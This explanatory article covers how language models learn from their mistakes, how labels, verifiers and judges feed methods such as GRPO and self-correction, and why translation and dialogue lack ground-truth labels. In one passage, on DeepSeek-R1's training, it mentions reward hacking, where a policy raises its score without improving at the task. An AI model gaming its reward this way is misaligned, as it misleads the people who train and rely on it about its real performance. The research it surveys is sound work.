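# Ground-truth labels in learning from errors, and why translation and dialogue lack them

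## Learning from errors and the labels it uses

In research on language models, learning from errors means improving a model by using its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in a text called the prompt and generates a continuation. Researchers developed most of these methods on mathematics and computer code, where a program can usually check whether an answer is right, but no such check exists for translation and conversation.

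In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions with stored answers, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution in which a model doubled 48 instead of halving it, got 96 for May, and answered 144. The stored answer is 72, so anyone can tell that 144 is wrong without reading the working.

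The French sentence "On verra bien" has several correct English translations. "We'll see" and "We shall see" both work, and "Time will tell" might be better than either in a newspaper column, though a parent putting off a child probably wouldn't say it. Any competent reader of French can tell that "One will see well" is wrong, but there is no answer key, and nobody could write one that listed every correct translation.

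### Labels, references and judges

An output is whatever a model generates in response to a prompt, and an error is an output, or part of one, that doesn't meet the task's requirements. A correctness label marks one output as right or wrong, such as a cross beside the wrong answer 144. Ground truth is the fact the label should be based on, here that 48 plus 24 is 72, and it stays the same whatever the model writes.

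Papers in this field often use "ground-truth label" for the stored answer itself, the 72. This causes no trouble unless a stored answer is false. One question in the dataset that Tong and colleagues built asks which meridian crosses Europe, Africa, Asia and North America, among other places. Google's PaLM 2 model answered the 180th, which the dataset correctly lists as a mistake. But the stored answer, the Cimarron meridian, is also wrong, because it is a surveyors' line in the Oklahoma Panhandle.

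A reference is an example of a good output. If a professional translator renders "On verra bien" as "We'll see", that reference gives one good translation, but it doesn't show whether a different translation is wrong. This limitation hardly matters in arithmetic, because if the reference answer is 72, any other final answer is wrong. In translation, a marker who treats the reference as the only correct answer will reject good translations.

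Correctness labels can come from a verifier, which is a program that computes them, or from a judge, which is a person or model that assesses outputs no program can check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds of program check: comparing an answer with a stored one, running generated code, and testing for a constraint such as a required format. Mroueh also notes that developers may use a language model as a judge when no stored answer exists.

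Even a good verifier can pass a bad output. Programmers commonly test code on sample inputs, and code that handles all of them may still fail on others. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Code that passes these tests but fails on other inputs is labeled "right" even though the ground truth is "wrong".

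### How a model can learn from a mistake

The methods that need the least compute leave the model unchanged and put past mistakes into its prompt. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, induced errors on a few worked examples, had the model write general principles for avoiding them, and added those principles to the prompt for new questions.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected faulty solutions from various models and used GPT-4 to find, explain and correct the bad step in each. They then fine-tuned models on the pairs of mistakes and corrections.

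In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only with penalties for wrong mathematical answers often matched or beat models that were also rewarded for right ones.

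Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can store lessons from their failures. The system in *Reflexion* (2023) turns a failure signal into a short written note for the next attempt. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory that holds strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues write each lesson into a small add-on to the model's weights. This raised success on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants, from 38.8% to 55.8%.

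A model can't learn from a mistake until someone or something has spotted it. Kansal and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, since the agent's own evaluation, a grader or a user has to detect the error. In the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ryo Kamoi, who surveyed attempts to have models correct themselves, calls error detection the bottleneck. The successes in the papers Kamoi reviewed often involved tasks with an obvious answer.

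A faulty detector can also add false lessons to memory. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined a ReasoningBank memory in which a judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded. When the agent ran on Gemini, 52.9% of the "success" entries for shopping tasks came from attempts that had failed. When it ran on GPT, the figure was 59.5%. The agent would later retrieve those entries as advice.

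### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the training reward on a correctness label. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. Developers had been scoring chatbot outputs with a reward model, a second network that learns from examples which answers people prefer. The Tulu team replaced the reward model with a verifier. For a GSM8K problem, the verifier extracts the final number from the output and gives 10 points if it matches the stored answer and zero otherwise.

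The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. The smaller of two models improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's test questions, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the idea further. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate during this training. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

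The algorithm behind that result is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how high a score to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each output an advantage:

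$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far the policy can move in one step and how far it can drift from a fixed earlier version.

Suppose the policy answers Natalia's problem four times and gets it right once, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The right answer lies 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.43. Dividing gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

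Mroueh gives the general form for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of the outputs is right, each right output gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With three right answers out of four, each success gets 0.58 and the single failure gets −1.73. The rarer outcome in the group gets the larger weight in absolute value.

In the basic version, every word of an output gets the same advantage. The solution that ended in 144 contains a correct addition, 48 + 96, but training penalizes that line as heavily as the mistaken doubling.

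If all four rollouts (sampled outputs) are wrong, or all four are right, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The spread of rewards within the group drives the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", in the words of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

This happens often enough to matter. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports a GRPO run, for a model that grades image quality, in which 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical rewards. *DAPO* (2025) avoids such groups by continuing to sample and discarding prompts on which the policy is always right or always wrong. This method also eliminated them in the image-grading project, but it needed almost twice as many sampled outputs and about 40% more training time, and the team went back to plain GRPO.

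Labeling an answer "wrong" is useful to GRPO only if another answer is labeled "right", or at least "less wrong". The formula accepts any numbers as rewards, so whoever supplies them is responsible for making them meaningful.

### The same arithmetic on a translation

If the policy translates "On verra bien" four times, as "We'll see", "We shall see", "Time will tell" and "One will see well", and a verifier compares each output with the reference "We'll see", the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages are therefore 1.73 for the first translation and −0.58 for each of the others. Training pushes the policy away from "We shall see" and "Time will tell", which are good translations, exactly as strongly as from "One will see well", which is a bad one.

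A judge who knows French could do better by accepting the first three translations. Each would then get an advantage of 0.58, and "One will see well" would get −1.73. But if the judge learns that the speaker is a parent talking to a small child and rejects "Time will tell", the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages 1, 1, −1, −1. "Time will tell" is now penalized instead of rewarded, although neither the French sentence nor the translation has changed.

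Tong and colleagues built two methods that use a model's past mistakes, one through the prompt and one through fine-tuning, and both improved results on most of the reasoning tests they tried. In their limitations section, they write that the prompting method may not suit tasks without "a distinct, objective label", such as machine translation and dialogue generation, where correctness can be subjective or depend on context. They add that the fine-tuning method needs a ground-truth label for every sample, which could rule it out where data are scarce.

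This is only a caution, since all their benchmarks came with answer keys and they ran no experiment on translation or dialogue. Still, other papers make a similar distinction. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, such as aesthetics and creativity. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), holds that RLVR applies only to verifiable tasks and that human feedback remains necessary for others.

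DeepSeek's engineers report that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. They trained R1 on general requests with a preference-based reward model for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it risked reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

The two cautions from Tong and colleagues describe different shortages of labels. A hard mathematics problem may lack a label because nobody has yet worked out the answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats this as a growing constraint, since stronger models need harder problems to learn from. But an answer exists, and enough money or effort might find it. For "On verra bien", a larger budget could pay for more reference translations and perhaps more judges, who may disagree, but there is no single correct translation to find.

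Translation and dialogue aren't entirely subjective either. "One will see well" is a mistake by any standard, and so is a chatbot forgetting what its user said two lines earlier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* deals with a similar imbalance in code, where a test can expose some bad programs but cannot show that a program is good. People regularly find errors in translations and conversations without an answer key, but it is difficult to turn what they find into something usable by a training method built for right-or-wrong labels.

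## What the label does in methods that learn from mistakes

A correctness label can serve four purposes in a method that learns from mistakes. It can identify the mistakes, such as the answer of 144 in the Natalia problem. It can guide an explanation or correction, because the faulty doubling is easier to find when the correct answer, 72, is known. It can set the training signal, which makes an output more likely or less likely. It can also determine when to stop revising, since a model that has reached 72 should not change its answer.

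Most methods need the label for only some of these jobs. This matters in translation and dialogue, where a substitute for the label may do one job well and another badly. For instance, a bilingual reader can often spot a bad translation but may have no clear way to decide when a decent one is finished.

### CoTErrorSet and self-rethinking

Tong and colleagues began with existing collections of questions and reference answers, covering arithmetic, logic and common sense among other subjects. They had PaLM 2 answer the questions and kept its wrong answers. Then they showed it each wrong answer with the reference answer and asked why it had made the mistake. The resulting dataset, CoTErrorSet, contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an explanation of the error for each question. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The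 paper gives the dataset's size as 558,960 questions in one place and 609,432 in another.

The label was used here both to pick out the wrong answers and to guide the explanations. PaLM 2 only had to explain the difference between two texts, not discover that it was wrong, and it could explain the difference badly. For a question about what poison harms, the dataset lists "Robots do not get hurt by poison" as faulty reasoning. PaLM 2 called this an incorrect generalization because robots are non-living and so not subject to biological effects, which is a reason to think the statement is true.

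Self-rethinking puts these stored mistakes into a prompt, in three steps:

1. The model answers a new question with chain of thought.
2. It reads a selection of past mistakes and decides whether its answer contains a similar one.
3. If it finds one, it writes a new answer and may check again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise the answer stands.

In the paper's demonstration, the model reviews its answer of 144, flags it as a mistake and corrects it to 72. No correctness label is available at this stage, so the model itself determines when to stop. The method needs labels only to build the store of mistakes.

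With one round of checking, self-rethinking raised PaLM 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.29% with chain of thought to 65.13%. Sampling three answers and taking the most common one gave 58.38%. On MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, self-rethinking reached 43.95%, but self-refine, in which the model criticizes its answer without seeing any past mistakes, reached 54.01%. These results are dated. Even in the same 2024 paper, GPT-4 scored 97.93% on GSM8K with chain of thought alone, which left little room for improvement, and 98.02% with self-rethinking.

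Tong and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. They varied what the model saw about past mistakes when it rechecked its answer:

| Material in the prompt | GSM8K (%) | LogiQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30 | 50.21 |
| Error types and reasons | 62.70 | 48.57 |
| Error types, reasons and correct examples | 65.70 | 51.01 |
| Error types, reasons, correct and incorrect examples | 65.13 | 49.21 |

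Without any of this material, PaLM 2 kept about 8 of the 8.8 points it had gained on GSM8K. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it scored higher without the material than with all of it. Adding the incorrect examples lowered both scores. If the team used all 1,319 of GSM8K's test questions, the difference between 64.30% and 65.13% is 11 questions.

The similar scores suggest that the past errors contributed little to the improvement, though Tong and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the method is flexible. In the version with no material, the model was presumably still asked to reconsider its answer, and that request seems to account for most of the gain. The self-rethinking results are therefore weak evidence that a model learns from a store of labeled mistakes.

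### Mistake tuning

Tong and colleagues' other method changes the model's weights. Mistake tuning trains a model on right and wrong reasoning together, with a prefix before each piece that marks it as a correct rationale or an incorrect one. If $Q$ is the question, $S$ the prefix and $R$ the reasoning, the training text is the three joined together, $p = Q \oplus S \oplus R$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|p|} \log P(p_t \mid p_{<t}).$$

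This is the ordinary loss for predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. It has no penalty for wrong reasoning. The model learns to produce both 144 and 72 for Natalia's problem, but each after a different prefix. The label identifies the mistakes and affects training by determining which prefix each solution gets. With the wrong prefix, the model would learn to write faulty reasoning where it should write sound reasoning.

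The team compared this with training on correct reasoning alone, using two sizes of Flan-T5, a small model from Google. The 780-million-parameter version improved from 42.79% to 48.95% on MathQA and from 14.28% to 18.36% on GSM8K. The 3-billion-parameter version gained about 5 points on MathQA but only half a point on GSM8K.

Mistake tuning also gives the model more text to train on, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing mistakes from the benefit of seeing more examples. An experiment from the previous year tried to separate them.

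### Corrections and advice

In LEMA (short for "learning from mistakes"), a 2023 method, An and colleagues had GPT-4 find, explain and correct the faulty steps in solutions whose final answers didn't match the answer key. GPT-4 didn't see the reference answer, unlike PaLM 2 in the making of CoTErrorSet. The team used the answer key again afterwards to discard any correction that ended in the wrong number.

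The team thus used the label both to find the mistakes and to choose which corrections the model would imitate in training. But a correct final number doesn't guarantee a good explanation. When the team read 50 corrections, they rated 35 excellent and 11 good. In the other 4, GPT-4 had missed the faulty step or explained it unreasonably.

Adding the corrections to ordinary training data raised LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K. To check that the gain didn't just come from having more data, An and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of examples, and four of the five models still did better with corrections included. This is firmer evidence than there is for mistake tuning, although the gains were small. Performance fell considerably without the explanations or the corrected solutions, and less without the location of the faulty step.

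Wang and Li (2023), in *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, use the label for all four jobs. Their system, SALAM, pairs a main model with a smaller "study assistant". In one practice question, Jane thinks the date is March 11, 2002, but it is a day later, and the main model has to give the date a month earlier. It answers February 11. The assistant compares this with the correct answer, February 12, and advises the model to identify the correct starting date before calculating.

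The main model keeps trying until it gets the right answer or runs out of attempts, and the system stores the model's mistakes and the advice. The label is used to identify mistakes, guide the advice and decide when to stop revising. In one version of SALAM it also provides the training signal, because Wang and Li fine-tuned the assistant only on advice that led to a right answer. Some of that advice may have contributed little to the right answer, because the practice questions were multiple choice and a model that is told "wrong" often enough can reach the answer by elimination.

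On new questions, the assistant retrieves similar past mistakes and gives advice without access to the answer. This raised Flan-T5's average accuracy from 42.4% to 48.6% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 76.6% to 85.3% on BBQ, which tests for social bias. The label had finished its work by then, as it had in self-rethinking, but the advice existed only because the practice questions had come with answers. (Experiments that take away the label that stops revision are a separate matter, and their results are much worse.)

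### Wrong answers without explanations

Explanations of mistakes take a lot of work to write, and models may not need them. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight worked examples. The first kind showed only questions and correct solutions, the second added a wrong solution to each question and an explanation of its error, and the third added the wrong solution without the explanation. Across seven models and four mathematics datasets, the third kind did best on average.

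When Llama 3 70B had to repair faulty solutions to competition-level problems, for example, it succeeded 20.6% of the time after seeing only correct examples, 21.8% with wrong answers and explanations, and 26.5% with wrong answers and no explanations. Cohere's Command R was one exception, solving 63.1% of GSM8K problems with correct examples alone and 60.5% when the prompt also included unexplained mistakes.

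This appears to conflict with An and colleagues, who found that explanations mattered, but they fine-tuned older models, while Alazraki and colleagues prompted newer ones. In SALAM, too, stored mistakes without advice lowered Flan-T5's BBH score to 37.9%, below its score with no help, possibly because SALAM's memory stored wrong answers without the right ones, so the model had nothing to compare them with.

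At most, these results remove the need for a label to guide explanations. Alazraki and colleagues still collected their wrong answers by checking the final number automatically, and they needed a correct solution to put next to each one. To use "One will see well" as a bad translation of "On verra bien", someone would still have to know that it was bad, even if nobody had to explain why.

### Penalizing wrong answers

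Reinforcement learning can use a wrong answer without a corrected version, by making the wrong answer less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* splits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) into two parts to see what each contributes. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on the right answers, and negative sample reinforcement trains only on the wrong ones.

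The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 7,500 competition problems. On the test problems, the model's first answer was right 63.2% of the time before training, 74.1% after training on right answers only and 75.7% after training on wrong answers only. GRPO, which used both, reached 76.3%. The difference between training on right answers only and wrong answers only was larger when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. Before training, at least one attempt was right for 96.9% of problems. Training on wrong answers only left that figure unchanged, but training on right answers only reduced it to 91.2%, because the model had settled on a narrower range of solutions.

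The explanation lies in where the probability goes. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose it has chosen a token $s$ with probability $\pi_s$ in an answer that turned out to be wrong. A training step then changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_s \propto -\pi_s(1-\pi_s), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\,\pi_s \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

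After writing "48" in Natalia's problem, the model might give multiplication a probability of 0.6 as the next operation, division 0.3 and addition 0.1. Suppose it multiplies, ends up at 144 and receives the penalty. The logit for multiplication falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units, while division gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and addition gains 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Most of the increase goes to division, the correct operation, even though the model was never shown a correct solution.

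The formula also preserves some of what the model has already learned. If the model has written "48 + 96 =" and gives "144" a probability of 0.99, the penalty on that token is only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the penalty barely affects this correct addition. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the penalties stop too.

This works only if the penalized answer is wrong and the other answers the model is likely to give include a better one. Suppose the model divides and gets the correct answer, 72, but a faulty answer key marks it wrong. The same formula then shifts probability away from division, mostly to multiplication. In translation, a verifier that rejects "We shall see" shifts probability to the other translations the model was likely to produce, whether good or bad.

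According to the paper's appendix, replacing the label with a quality score creates a further difficulty. Training with a learned reward model usually compares each output's score with the average of its batch, so the same output can be rewarded in a weak batch and penalized in a strong one. A negative value then means only that the output scored below the batch average, not that it is wrong. The paper leaves open whether its results would carry over to subjective tasks, and its experiments mainly used Qwen models. Performance also declined after hundreds of steps of purely negative training, though including the right answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this.

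### Which wrong answers teach the most

More recently, researchers have studied whether some mistakes are more useful than others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer multiple-choice questions, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first. An option therefore scored well if it looked like a right answer and unlike a wrong one.

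With Mistral-7B, a small open model, accuracy was 60.0% before training and 66.3% after training on right answers alone. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Much of the improvement came from going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret think so few examples can't have taught the model much science, and instead helped it use knowledge it already had.

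They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. One question asks which substance is a compound, and the right answer is table salt. Its wrong answers include "salt water", which is a near miss, "reduce the energy requirements", which comes from a different science question, and "is playing the piano", which comes from an unrelated test. The near misses helped most, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, better than training on right answers alone.

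The most useful mistakes are also the hardest to label. Anyone can tell without an answer key that "is playing the piano" is not a chemical compound, but using "salt water" as a wrong answer requires knowing that it's a mixture. Translation has the same problem. A random English sentence is a safe example of a bad translation of "On verra bien", but finding a plausible bad one takes someone who knows French. These experiments covered only multiple-choice tests, however, and the two-copy method can't easily generate text.

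By contrast, Wang and Li found that putting randomly chosen wrong options into prompts mostly lowered accuracy. They suggest that an arbitrary wrong option doesn't show what the model itself gets wrong. Whether the mistake goes into the prompt or into training may also matter.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write well-organized, convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They then trained other models on pairs of one correct solution and one convincing wrong one, so that the correct solution became more likely relative to the wrong one. The average gain over models that had already gone through reinforcement learning was less than a point for each of the three models tested. Training on pairs with ordinary wrong answers did worse, and lowered the smallest model's average by about four points.

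An example from Di and colleagues shows why a quality score couldn't have replaced the answer key. Their reward model gave a correct solution 3.21 and a convincing wrong one 3.34, and only the final answer showed which was correct. When they dropped the requirement that the manufactured answers be wrong, correct solutions could enter the rejected half of the pairs. A model trained on those pairs averaged 26.99% on five mathematics tests, compared with 34.53% for the full method and 33.28% with no additional training.

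Other researchers have trained models to imitate wrong answers rather than avoid them. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a stronger model's mathematical reasoning, using either solutions that matched the answer key or solutions that didn't. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 68.24% in mathematics when trained on the matching solutions, against 63.75% with the non-matching ones. But training on the non-matching solutions gave much better results on general reasoning (75.81%, against 65.85%).

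Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of reasoning in the wrong answers, but their own error analysis suggests that many of those answers may not have been wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorted the 3,660 non-matching mathematics solutions by type of error, put 2,599 of them under "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who adopted the same categories, say this category covers incorrect reference answers and failures to read the model's answer properly. If Gemini was right, about 71% of the solutions may have been mislabeled. Imitating a mislabeled solution may not harm a model, whereas negative reinforcement would have penalized that solution.

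Even a solution with a wrong final answer can contain a lot of sound reasoning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 41.67% on the 2024 AIME competition. The same model trained on correct solutions scored 52.75%, and the standard instruction-tuned version scored 10%. The wrong solutions often included checks of earlier work or attempts at another approach.

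Yang and colleagues therefore wanted a label for each step. Their method divides a wrong solution into steps and reduces the penalty on the good ones, or even rewards them. An answer key doesn't show which steps are good, so they used two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a network trained to score mathematical reasoning, and accepted a step only if both rated it good. Their rules also count a step as incorrect if it merely continues from a mistake, so the addition 48 + 96 = 144 would be marked incorrect even though the sum is right.

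## Models judging their own errors without a label

When nobody can supply a correctness label, the model's own judgment of its answer is an obvious substitute. A model that answered 144 to Natalia's problem could check its working, find the step where it wrongly doubled 48, and try again. Researchers call this self-correction, and several papers in 2023 reported large gains from it.

### What the oracle label contributed

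*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined where those gains came from. It followed the three steps of the earlier papers, in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using the review. The earlier experimenters had also relied on an oracle label, which shows whether an answer is actually correct and would be unavailable in real use. They ended the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model only revised wrong answers.

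With the oracle label and up to two rounds of revision, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 improved its accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without the label, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two. On GSM8K, it rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the label and fell to 74.7% without it. GPT-4 also got worse without the label, dropping from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, though on a sample of only 200 questions.

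CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a label that says when to stop gives away a good deal by itself. Suppose that, instead of letting the model revise, someone guesses at random among the options not yet tried. At the start, 24.2% of the answers are wrong. The first guess has four options left and fixes a quarter of them, which leaves 18.15% wrong. The second guess has three options left and fixes a third of those:

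$$75.8 + \frac{24.2}{4} + \frac{18.15}{3} \approx 87.9$$

Huang and colleagues calculated this figure without running an experiment, and it is within two points of what GPT-3.5 achieved by reviewing its answers. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 91.0%, compared with the 85.5% it reached by revising its own answers. Four random guesses would bring any model to 100%.

The label had also kept the model from changing right answers. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days. It then reviewed this answer, reported a mistake that wasn't there, and changed the total to $37.50. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options are usually related to the question, so asking the model to look for problems could easily push it towards one of them.

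Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the damage on GSM8K by rewording the request, without success. They point out that choosing a prompt because it works on a benchmark requires using the benchmark's labels.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model's revision might fail because the model can't find its mistakes or because it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly about such mistakes. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake, or correctly reported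 that there was none, in 52.87% of the solutions.

For the second test, the team told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. On puzzles about keeping track of swapped objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the team picked the step at random. About 7% of the right answers became wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable error-finders and estimated that locating mistakes with 60–70% accuracy would make the method worthwhile on most of the puzzles. The small error-finder they trained was usually more accurate than prompting, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

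Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same pattern across the literature. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a prompted model could generate such feedback for itself in general tasks. The survey gives three circumstances in which self-correction does work:

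- An outside source, such as a program that runs the code or a search engine, provides reliable feedback.
- The developers have fine-tuned the model to give feedback or make corrections, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A list of politicians born in New York qualifies, because the model can check one name at a time.

Kamoi and colleagues also found that some reported successes had started from needlessly poor first answers. One of their examples is self-refine, the method that beat self-rethinking on MathQA. In its original experiments, which included dialogue, the model was given weak or even wrong instructions for the first attempt and proper ones for the revision. Some of the improvement may have come from the better instructions.

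Translation fits the third circumstance badly. A model can check whether a translation preserves a name or a number, but deciding whether "Time will tell" suits its context takes about as much skill as translating the sentence.

### What newer models have changed

Reasoning models write long working before they give a final answer, and often check it as they go. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), reflections after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

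Models may be able to correct more of their own errors than they do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same error either as someone else's text or as part of the model's own output, and measured how much less often the model corrected it in the second case. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, as *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. However, these errors were planted, and a model that can correct them when prompted may still change correct answers.

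Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. A second pass without outside feedback lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

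$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH.$$

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong. Because it had many more right answers to begin with, this meant 122 answers corrected and 159 made wrong. At the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would have gained about two and a half points. Revision at these rates helps only if a model's initial accuracy is below about 87%.

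Having a model revise only selected answers can help. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ dropped from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a small classifier chose which answers to revise. Zhang trained such classifiers on answers labeled right or wrong, so the method still needed labels for training. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory, and the test procedures varied between models.

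Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report better results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Across five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a second look improved the pooled scores on every benchmark. The clearest gains were on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong.

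The team then had two other models rate how checkable each task was in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Self-correction tended to help more on the more checkable tasks (rank correlation 0.65). On tasks rated low for both checkability and the amount of reasoning required, such as movie recommendation, it produced little or no gain and sometimes made results worse.

Of the tasks tested, the closest to translation was Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words, and many clues may work. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, but the other four models improved. Self-correction can therefore be useful even when a task has several good answers, but having several makes it hard for a model to judge when its first answer is good enough, as with a decent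 translation.

Training can make models better at checking for errors. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a counting problem that a model answered with 54 instead of the correct 48. An untrained verifier model correctly marked the answer "incorrect", but its explanation endorsed the reasoning behind it. The verdict could have served as a correctness label, but the explanation would have been useless for correcting the answer. In another example, the trained verifier pointed to the flawed step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek similarly trained a model to find problems in its own mathematical proofs and rewarded it for fixing them before it answered. DeepSeek also had to add a second check to catch cases where the verifier reported problems that did not exist.

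The 2023 results therefore no longer hold as a general claim about what models can do. The largest gains still come from tasks where the model can check its answer against explicit requirements.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

An agent that stores lessons has to decide whether each attempt succeeded before choosing what kind of lesson to write. In *ReasoningBank*, a language model judges success by reading the record of the attempt, without a ground-truth label.

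Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 72.7% of its verdicts on a set of online shopping tasks. Even so, the memory raised the agent's success rate on these tasks from 39.0% to 49.7%. The rate was 46.5% when the memory held only lessons from apparent successes, so the lessons from apparent failures helped too.

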